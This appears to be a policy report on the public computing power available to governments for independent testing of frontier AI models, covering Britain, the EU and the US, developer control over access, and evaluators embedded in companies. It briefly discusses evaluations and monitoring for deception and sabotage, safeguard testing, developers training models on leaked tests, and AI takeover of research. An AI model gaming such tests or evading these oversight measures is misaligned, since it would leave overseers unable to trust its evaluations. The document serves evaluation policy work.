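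Until July 2026, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also funded Isambard-AI. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AISI to the Cabinet Office and divided the department's other work among several ministries, but did not name the one that would take over AIRR. AISI is now closer to the prime minister, which might help in a crisis, but a request to clear Isambard-AI may have to pass between departments instead of staying within one.

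AISI might also monitor what others run on Isambard-AI. O'Malley understood in early 2024 that the institute would help approve projects on the machine and could examine their code, though nobody had settled the details. During a freeze, project approval and code review would help AISI check that nobody was using the public machine for forbidden training.

### The British expansion plan

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government promised to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaflops by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. That is about 109,000 H100e, measured in the same way as Isambard-AI. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone had more than 13 times as much in November 2026.

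Twentyfold growth in five years is about 1.8-fold a year, whereas world capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If both rates held, Britain could meet its target and still have a shrinking share of the world's compute. The target is also loosely defined, because the roadmap does not specify a number format and explains an exaflop by comparing it to a billion people with calculators. Some newer chips have 4-bit modes that are faster still, so the government could nominally reach 420 exaflops with much less than a twentyfold increase in useful training speed.

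By late 2026 the main addition was Zenith, a £36 million upgrade of Cambridge's Dawn supercomputer with AMD chips. In July 2024, while Isambard-AI was still under construction, Dawn was offering limited early access to around 400 Intel chips, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament. Zenith launched in June 2026 and is about six times as fast as Dawn, Hazell reports. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists Isambard-AI and Zenith as the two machines in the AIRR programme. The upgrade is a modest gain for AIRR as a whole, because Dawn seems to have added little to its capacity. The roadmap's figure for AIRR in 2025 was 21 exaflops, no more than Isambard-AI's headline speed alone.

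Larger machines are planned. The new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, with up to £750 million of funding, will serve both conventional simulation and AI. In June 2026 the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* set out a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. According to Hazell, it includes a separate £750 million AI supercomputer that will join AIRR in 2030. The money includes £400 million for specialised chips, some of them designed for inference. Such chips could suit evaluation well if AISI's testing software and the models run on them.

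Part of the expansion will be outside government control. The roadmap combines public supercomputers with rented cloud capacity, and the UK government added a call for cloud access to AIRR in July 2026. The roadmap also says private partners may design, build and operate new machines, with the government keeping "strategic control". Unless the contracts with private providers cover emergencies, the government could control much less than the full 420 exaflops of public compute.

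### The EU's machines and the AI Office

JUPITER, the largest public supercomputer in the EU's EuroHPC programme, is in Jülich, Germany, and has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. Britain also belongs to EuroHPC, so British researchers can apply for time on some of its machines.

Supercomputer rankings are a poor guide to a machine's usefulness for AI because they are based on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations. TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* reproduces the June 2025 list, in which Italy's Leonardo ranked tenth with 241 petaFLOP/s and Isambard-AI eleventh with 217. Leonardo has nearly 14,000 Nvidia A100s, an older type of chip. At the standard A100's 16-bit peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, they would reach about 4.3 exaFLOP/s, compared with 5.4 for Isambard-AI. Leonardo's customised A100s are somewhat faster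 than the standard version, but not enough to close the gap.

The European Commission also plans AI "gigafactories", which it described in 2025 as sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each, built with private partners. In November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. Seven sites of that size would have about 700,000 chips, well over 100 times as many as Isambard-AI. The amount available for testing models would depend on how the public and private partners divide the computing time.

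The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, is the body most likely to need public compute. AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers, whereas the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code.

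The Act does not provide any chips, however. The AI Office has no publicly known supercomputer or reserved share of EuroHPC for its evaluations. A 2024 proposal would have given it a discretionary compute fund, but there is no public sign that the Commission created one. With such a fund, the Office could rent chips for an urgent test without waiting for a EuroHPC allocation.

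## The National AI Research Resource and US laboratory machines

The US Department of Energy has far more AI chips than Britain's public research programme, but CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, has no publicly known right to use either those chips or NAIRR. NAIRR supports university research and teaching, and the department's machines mostly support science at its own laboratories.

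### How NAIRR works

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply through a central website for time on machines that federal agencies already fund, and for cloud credits, software and model access donated by companies. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own. By September 2025 the pilot included NSF, 14 other agencies and 28 private partners, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), NSF's call for proposals to run the programme's next stage.

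The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*), but NSF is making it permanent. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). The centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computers, build a new national portal, train and support users, and gradually take over the pilot's functions (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

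NSF barred the centre from spending any of the $35 million on buying or operating the hardware that researchers use, including AI chips. The centre also can't do research itself or run competitions to choose and fund new machines. It can therefore make NAIRR's existing computing supply easier to use, but any increase has to come from other federal budgets or from donors. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years, and later payments depend on that performance, on NAIRR's priorities and on whether money is available.

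NAIRR has more than doubled its number of users since mid-2025. It reached over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months, and Bruch puts the number at about 900 after two and a half years. In May 2026 an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)* (2026), listed more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students. By September NSF counted over 800 projects. The totals differ partly because some include educators and others count only research. When NSF announced the operations centre, it did not give a 2026 budget for NAIRR as a whole or say how much compute the projects had received.

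In an emergency, the operations centre would be useful mainly for information. Its job includes tracking which computers are available, so its staff could quickly tell officials where to find free chips, but they could not remove other users from chips already in use.

Security could be an obstacle too. NSF wants the centre to set security requirements while emphasising "openness, reciprocity, and transparency". Those principles suit a shared research service, but a developer would probably want much stricter rules before putting an unreleased model's weights on one of these machines.

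An early proposal for NAIRR could have made it more directly useful for testing closed models. Before NAIRR existed, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that it should give researchers access to large models as well as to chips and data. They proposed a public platform that would host some models and connect researchers to others on the developers' computers. Researchers could spend their NAIRR allowances on either. The three expected this access to be cheap, estimating that one study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had needed less than $100 of compute, and thought the hard part would be persuading companies to take part.

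If NAIRR had hosted a model on its own platform, researchers could have tested it without the developer seeing their questions. For closed models, NAIRR now relies on access that companies donate.

### Where the figure of 5,000 H100s comes from

The most detailed public estimate of NAIRR's capacity is from 2024, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) added up the peak speeds of the pilot's six public computing resources as of April. The total was 3.77 exaFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which CSET equated to about 5,000 H100s. It does not include cloud time donated by companies.

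Even for those six resources, 5,000 is a high estimate. Dividing 3.77 exaFLOP/s by 5,000 chips gives 0.75 petaFLOP/s each, which matches a slower version of the H100. The standard version runs at 0.99 petaFLOP/s, which lowers the total to about 3,800 chips. The total would be only about 1,900 in Epoch AI's H100e, because most of the chips were too old to have an 8-bit mode. By the same measure, Isambard-AI has 5,448.

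The 3.77 exaFLOP/s is also the speed of the machines running flat out with nobody else on them. In practice many were already nearly full, and other scientists were using them for work such as climate and materials simulations. NAIRR could award only part of the time. CSET therefore made a second calculation, multiplying each machine's speed by the hours that AI projects had actually been given. The result was 3.2 yottaFLOP, or 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing the work by the speed shows how small the allocation was:

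3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s ≈ 850,000 seconds, or just under 10 days.

All the projects together therefore had the equivalent of ten days on the full set of machines, or about 900,000 chip-hours in standard H100s. By comparison, a single research team on Isambard-AI can get up to 1.4 million.

OpenAI has never disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. CSET used an Epoch AI estimate to calculate that the training run would take 64 days on all the NAIRR machines at full speed. That implies about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six and a half times NAIRR's whole allocation. CSET thought the allocation was probably enough to train GPT-3.5 once, if the hardware ran at full efficiency.

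Real training runs achieve much less than peak speed. At 40% of peak, the allocation would yield about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train the Swiss *Apertus* model. No team could have used the whole allocation for one model, because the time was divided among many projects at six computing centres with different kinds of hardware.

The allocation figure is somewhat too low because CSET left out 750,000 hours that NAIRR had not yet assigned to a particular machine. If all of those hours had gone to Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer, once the world's fastest, the total would have been about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still only a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4.

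Summit supplied 87.5% of NAIRR's 3.77 exaFLOP/s. CSET warned that it was due to close in October 2024, and Oak Ridge shut it down that autumn. The other resources had about 0.47 exaFLOP/s in total, equal to fewer than 500 standard H100s. Training GPT-4 on those alone would have taken 512 days at full speed. Nagar and Eaves still gave NAIRR's capacity as roughly 5,000 H100s in 2025, a figure that mostly counts Summit.

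There seems to be no newer public total. Universities have since added machines including DeltaAI in Illinois and Vista in Texas, which opened in 2024 with about 600 GH200 superchips each. Adding these two to the capacity that remained after Summit closed gives the equivalent of around 1,700 H100s, though that omits other additions and any later closures. NAIRR projects also share DeltaAI and Vista with other users.

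The most likely successor to Summit is the national computing facility that TACC is building for NSF. TACC's executive director, Dan Stanzione, says it will provide the computing that NAIRR users need for large projects. TACC planned the facility's main machine, Horizon, with about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, nominally around 9,000 H100e. That is far more than NAIRR's public machines had even with Summit. But NAIRR's share of Horizon's time could again be small, so safety researchers would need to know the allocation as well as the speed.

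### The Energy Department's new machines

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, most of which it built for high-precision simulation. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, has said it needs a new generation of AI machines alongside them, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). MeriTalk reported that he also believes the federal government and universities don't have enough AI compute.

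Gil leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting the laboratories' computers, data and experiments to AI. The department has announced three large AI machines for it. The table converts their chips to H100e using the manufacturers' 8-bit speeds. By this measure, an AMD MI355X equals about 2.5 H100s and a Blackwell chip about 2.3.

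| Machine | Laboratory | Main partners | AI chips | Approximate H100e | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD, Oracle | About 10,000 AMD MI355X | 25,000 | Running |
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 23,000 | Due in 2026; no public sign of opening |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 230,000 | In development |

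Lux went live in November 2026 as the first Genesis supercomputer (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). It entered the Top500 list at number 14 and is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Lux has four to five times as many H100e as Isambard-AI, but only about 1.5% of what OpenAI had in December 2025.

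The timing of the Argonne machines is less certain. The Department of Energy promised in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* that work on Equinox would begin immediately and that the machine would arrive in 2026. By the summer of 2026, the *Genesis Mission* page of Argonne's computing facility (ALCF) still described both systems as "in early stages of development". If Lux was the first Genesis machine to go live, Equinox had not gone live by 20 November.

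Solstice would make the biggest difference. It would have more than 40 times as many H100e as Isambard-AI, and more still if the partners switched to newer chips before building it. But Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, found it unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would be built or exactly what research it was for. Until the partners settle those points, nobody can say how much of the machine the government will control.

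Oracle's role raises a similar question about the smaller machines. Lockwood says Lux runs on Oracle's cloud system and thinks Equinox will be a private region of Oracle's cloud inside Argonne's data centre. Oracle's staff usually operate such a region, even though it is in the customer's building. They would see when the government was using many chips, and their employer rents computing power to OpenAI.

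The department also has older machines that could run AI. Argonne's Aurora has more than 60,000 Intel chips, six times as many chips as Lux, and already supports Genesis research. Engineers would need to adapt software to use it for testing, since most AI developers write for Nvidia's or Google's chips. Argonne is also installing three smaller AI systems with Nvidia and other partners, according to UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*.

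### Who uses the Genesis machines

The main users are the laboratories' own scientists and outside teams whose projects the Department of Energy selects. The department had chosen 297 projects by October 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Argonne lists fusion, nuclear energy, materials, quantum science and national security among the subjects. Researchers can reach the computers through the American Science Cloud, a shared system for training large models and running experiments across several laboratories.

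Argonne also hosts large language models on its own computers for researchers to use. This service resembles part of what Anderljung and colleagues wanted from NAIRR. Argonne built it for science, but a safety researcher could use it to test an open-weight model without sending any questions to the model's developer.

As part of Genesis, a group of laboratories, universities and companies called the Transformational AI Models Consortium is developing evaluation and safety tools for scientific AI systems. A typical use might be checking whether a model that controls an experiment gives reproducible results. Argonne's account of Genesis does not mention testing companies' frontier models for security risks.

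The Department of Energy has relevant expertise. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024. Such tests need weapons scientists who can recognise a dangerous answer, and they are harder to find than chips. The department could run the tests through an API, but it would need the model's weights and its own computers to keep classified questions from the developer.

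Companies also play a large part in Genesis. In October 2026, 11 of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to its industry consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google contributed too. The first 278 project teams also included more companies than universities, national laboratories or non-profit organisations.

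The pledge would probably be worth less than its stated $2.4 billion in an emergency. Part of it is software, and the companies presumably value their tools and credits at their own prices. Credits for running OpenAI's models would not give the government control of any chips, and a freeze might restrict the services the companies pledged.

Funding is tight even for Genesis's scientific work. Lockwood describes Genesis as a redirection of existing Energy Department resources, launched without additional funding, and understands that the $293 million in research awards announced in March 2026 was not new investment either. Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Whoever is right, laboratories that have already had to fight for their budgets may resist giving up computer time for AI testing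 unless they are paid for it.

### CAISI's budget

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. For the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI work. CAISI's share was $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, therefore put CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million, which is one-thirteenth of what OpenAI alone has pledged to Genesis.

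The White House has supported more funding for CAISI. Michael Kratsios, its science director, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The president requested $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, and the increase would pay for faster tests of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. But the fiscal year began under a stopgap funding law, which normally keeps agencies at the previous year's level. CAISI was probably still working from its $10 million appropriation in early December, without the loan.

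IFP calculated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks the administration gave it in the 2025 AI Action Plan. A limited version would cost $26 million a year, close to the president's request. It could run basic tests for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks but would have little capacity for other work. A fully equipped version would have 184 staff and cost $84 million.

In August 2026, IFP published a report on the risks of AI systems taking over AI research. It called on Congress to provide at least $84 million, arguing that planning for and managing the government's response would probably take far more staff and money than the original tasks.

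### How much of the $84 million is for compute

IFP did not publish a dollar figure for compute in its summary of the $84 million, but its method gives one. It started with staff costs and overheads, then added 10% of that sum for contracts and grants and 8% for compute:

base × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = $84 million, so base ≈ $71 million and compute ≈ $5.7 million.

If renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, $5.7 million would buy about 2.3 million chip-hours, or 260 chips running all year. That is about 5% of what Isambard-AI supplies. It would be enough to run several large open-weight models at once, but not to train anything close to a frontier model. If CAISI spent the same proportion of its $15 million budget on compute, it would have about $1 million, enough to rent 46 chips all year. CAISI's compute spending is not public.

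The 8% is a rough planning ratio that ties compute to the number of staff. In practice the cost also depends on how many models CAISI tests, how long each test runs and whether its staff only question a model or retrain it. IFP points out that testers have to try different tools and set-ups to find out what a model can really do. If each new model needs longer tests, the compute bill could rise quickly even if CAISI's staff doesn't grow.

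Still, IFP was right to put most of the money into people. CAISI can test closed models over an API on the developers' chips, but it needs specialists to design the tests and check the results. Buying more chips also wouldn't help a government test a model it can't access. IFP reports that the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still could not use Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release.

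### What CAISI can use

There is no public sign that CAISI owns a large computer or has reserved time on anyone else's, whereas AISI has a public promise of priority access to Isambard-AI. CAISI could rent chips from a cloud company, use NIST's or ask the Energy Department for help. IFP expects CAISI to develop some tests with other departments, particularly for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but does not say whose computers would run them.

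Renting is the simplest option for routine work. CAISI could put an open-weight model on a few dozen rented chips and test it without involving the developer. To test an unreleased closed model, it would need the developer's permission and a computer secure enough to hold the weights. The developer might prefer that CAISI's staff work at its offices on its machines, which would save the government money but let the developer see more of the tests.

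IFP's August recommendations would take CAISI partly in that direction. IFP recommends placing CAISI staff inside frontier companies and letting CAISI pay those companies for priority safety research, for example by subsidising their alignment teams' compute. It also wants CAISI and industry to set up hardware testbeds that government, companies and non-profit organisations could use to develop ways of verifying that AI companies and countries are keeping to an agreement. The same chips might be useful for model testing if their operators allowed it.

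IFP also recommends trying out better protection for model weights in a government facility. If that worked, it could remove one of the main obstacles to testing closed models on public machines. But none of IFP's 23 recommendations is to reserve part of Lux, Equinox or Solstice for CAISI.

The government could give CAISI computing time without buying a new supercomputer. A tenth of Lux would be equivalent to about 2,500 H100 chips, nearly ten times as many as IFP's compute budget would cover. CAISI and the Energy Department could sign an agreement on how many chips CAISI would get, how quickly, and who could see its work. The Economy Act, which lets federal agencies buy services from one another, would probably allow CAISI to pay for the time. But the department could offer only its own share of Lux's time, unless AMD and the other partners agreed to give up some of theirs.

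## Which independent tests need the state's own machines

Most tests of frontier models run on the developer's chips, and many work well enough there. A government needs other machines if it wants to hide its test questions from the developer, or to examine and alter a model's weights without supervision. For a closed model, it also needs a copy of the weights.

### Three meanings of independence

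People may call a test independent because someone other than the developer judges the results, because the tester can use the model without the developer's permission, or because the model runs on chips the developer does not control. A test can be independent in one of these ways and not in the others.

In AISI's sabotage tests of Claude models and GPT-5, for example, the institute judged the results, but the developers controlled both the chips and access to the models. Conversely, if a developer borrowed Isambard-AI to test its own model, the state would own the chips, but the developer would still judge the results.

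A supercomputer gives a government control only of the hardware. For independent judgement, the government also has to hire skilled staff and keep the right to publish what they find, and it needs an agreement or a law to get access to companies' models. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including model versions without safeguards where appropriate. But *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) notes that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

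### What access each test needs

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation organisations and elsewhere, and sorted access to AI models into levels. With black-box access, a tester can send requests and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and often lets the tester train it further. White-box access includes the weights, the model's intermediate calculations and its training data. More access allows more rigorous tests but also creates more opportunities for theft. Google supported the project. It did not cover testing by government regulators, but the levels can describe any outside tester's access.

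The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of test.

| Test | Access needed | Whose chips run the model | What the developer can see or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets and agent tasks | API, ideally including a version without safeguards | The developer's | Sees questions and answers unless it agrees not to log them; can slow or end access |
| Safeguard testing | The full service, with safeguards that testers can switch on and off | The developer's | Sees the attacks; can block accounts or change the safeguards mid-test |
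| Fine-tuning | A fine-tuning API, or the weights | The developer's, unless the tester has the weights | Sees the training examples; can refuse them or withdraw the altered model |
| Inspection of internals | The weights, or a tool for reading intermediate calculations | The developer's for closed models | Chooses what the tool shows; can withdraw it |
| Tests of open-weight models | Published weights | The tester's, owned or rented | Nothing, once the tester has a copy |

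AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year, describes several kinds of test for which an API is enough. In a question set, the model answers questions on a dangerous subject, and another model grades the answers using expert-written marking schemes. In an agent test, the model gets software tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. AISI also asks specialists to probe models at length, and runs studies comparing people who have a model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

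The tester can run the simulated environment an agent works in on its own ordinary servers while the model runs on the developer's chips. One of AISI's simulated company networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack route that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Those tokens pass through the developer's API, so the developer would have a detailed record of the test if it kept logs. The developer could also slow the test by limiting requests per minute. Delays could do real harm before a launch, because even AISI's quickest round of automated testing takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting.

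The state's own machines are least useful for testing safeguards. Some safeguards are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Others are part of the developer's service, including classifiers that screen requests, monitoring for misuse, and bans on suspicious users. A government with only the weights could test the refusals but not the rest. AISI therefore asks developers for a "helpful only" version of a model alongside the version they plan to release, and for the ability to turn the other safeguards on and off. Comparing the versions helps separate what a model can do from what a member of the public could get it to do. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), for instance, OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network while their cyber safeguards were disabled, so the result does not show what they would do in public use.

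The developer sees the attacks in a safeguard test, and is usually meant to, because it has to fix the weaknesses they exploit. A tester might still want to keep a few attacks secret to try on the next model.

The case for using the state's own machines is much stronger for tests that involve fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning may reveal abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. To use a developer's fine-tuning API, the tester has to upload the examples, so the developer can see exactly which ability the tester is worried about. A government with the weights on its own machine could run the same test without sending the examples anywhere.

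Inspection means recording a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output. Researchers might look for a pattern that appears when the model is being deceptive, then alter the activations to see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers who test only inputs and outputs can mistake the cause of a model's behaviour, according to research that Hurel and colleagues cite. A developer can let outsiders inspect a model on its own chips, so inspection does not strictly require a state machine. But outsiders can then run only the calculations that the developer's tools allow, and researchers often don't know in advance which ones they will want.

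Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. A tester can run them privately and alter them freely, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the tester's copy. AISI reported that it did not use the developers' own services for its July 2026 tests of open-weight models, but it did not say whether it used the state's own machines. Rented chips may be good enough for this kind of work.

Even with an open-weight model, the developer may see tests run before it releases the weights. NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, but the Chinese company Moonshot was not due to release the model's weights until the end of the month, so AISI and CAISI presumably tested it over an API.

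### The argument for state machines

The argument for giving governments their own machines is that they can't otherwise trust test results, because a developer can see any test that runs on its machines and can cut the tester off at any time.

A developer can see the tests and could train its next model to pass them. This risk is greatest for question sets with fixed answers. AISI has asked developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests. An outsider would struggle to verify such a promise, though a developer caught breaking it would lose a lot of trust. Testers can also write new questions for each model, though this takes time and makes results harder to compare with earlier ones. Neither remedy is enough for classified questions, which the developer should never receive.

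A developer can also cut off access to a model. Because it controls the weights as well as the chips, the state's own machines protect against this only if the government has the weights or can get them. If the government runs the weights on its own machines, the developer cannot slow the test, switch off the model or replace it with a new version halfway through. But the developer can still refuse to hand over the next model. It might also be more willing to offer an API than a copy of the weights, since it can close an API but cannot undo a leak. A government that insisted on having the weights could end up with less access than one that accepted an API.

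Even if the government has the weights, the argument supports only the use of chips that the developer does not control, which the state need not own. A cloud company with no stake in the developer could supply them for most tests. State ownership matters when the government cannot give a cloud company access to the material, or when it needs a guarantee that the chips will be available at short notice. These conditions are fairly narrow, but tests of whether a model can help someone build nuclear or biological weapons could easily meet them.

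### The withheld models of autumn 2026

In September 2026, AISI lost early access to new American models even though it had been promised priority on a British supercomputer. By 9 September, Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model.

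Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official described this as the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day.

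On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times saw the reversal as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher notes that it followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

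Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI was without Mythos 5.1 for longer, at least 32 days if access to that model also returned on 11 October.

The loss was more serious for some models than for others. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI could presumably have used these like any other customer, with the safeguards on, but it lost the chance to test them before launch, when its findings might still have changed the developers' plans. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations, so AISI could not have got it even as a customer.

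More computing power would not have helped with any of this. Even if ministers had cleared every other user off Isambard-AI, AISI would have had no new American model to run on its 5,448 chips. US agencies saw new models first, although CAISI had no publicly known claim on a large government computer. Britain's testers had better hardware, but only access mattered for testing those particular models.

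An agreement to send weights to Britain might not have solved the problem, because the White House could have asked developers to withhold those too. It can also do more than ask, as its June export order against Anthropic showed. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Similar controls could presumably cover a transfer of weights.

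The US government would have found it harder to stop AISI from studying model weights that were already in Britain. A government's own computers are therefore more useful in a dispute if it has negotiated for weights beforehand.

### What a state can test without permission

Open-weight models are the most capable models a government can test without anyone's consent. The further they are behind the frontier, the less useful they are for understanding it.

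AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute compared the models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes, with five attempts at each task, and on simulated networks where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack.

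On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the network "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI has fewer networks than short tasks, so it considers the network result weaker evidence. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not look for the best set-up for each one.

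Other measurements give similar figures:

| Source | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General capability, across many benchmarks | 4 months on average |

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a separate Epoch AI index of cyber ability and found that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on that index, lagged by 6 to 7 months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held" by the end of the year. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new simulated networks, the model matched a closed model from June.

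The gap can look much smaller on general benchmarks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete AISI's hardest network, while GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, which AISI described in early December as its hardest, in every completed run. A government that judged the gap from general benchmarks could badly underestimate what the closed models can do in a cyberattack.

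Waiting even a few months for open-weight models to catch up can also make a big difference. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. In July the best open-weight model it had tested was still at the level of closed models from before those jumps. A government without access to closed models would have had to plan its defences against abilities it could not yet study. By November both that government and attackers could have run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their own machines.

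These lags apply only to abilities. A government cannot learn whether a particular closed model would sabotage safety research, or whether its safeguards can withstand an attack, by testing another company's open-weight model. Researchers can use open-weight models to develop methods for answering such questions, and AISI's Model Transparency team does some work that requires weights. But researchers need access to the closed model to apply those methods to it.

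Hardware is less of a constraint here than the uncertain supply of models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up about 3 terabytes, or 0.6% of Isambard-AI's fast memory. Nobody can recall weights that a government has already downloaded, but a company can decide not to publish its next model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators can also test a model on the developer's equipment instead of the government's. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff use the company's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They each work within an agreed scope and publish independently,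 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

These evaluators can learn things that a copy of a model's weights would not show, such as whether a company ignored a warning or how much its own researchers rely on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that they check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also argues that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or competitors, so Anthropic would rather show it to evaluators and have them publish their conclusions.

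METR's first report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how this can go wrong. The evaluators studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make the risk worse, but readers still can't check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions.

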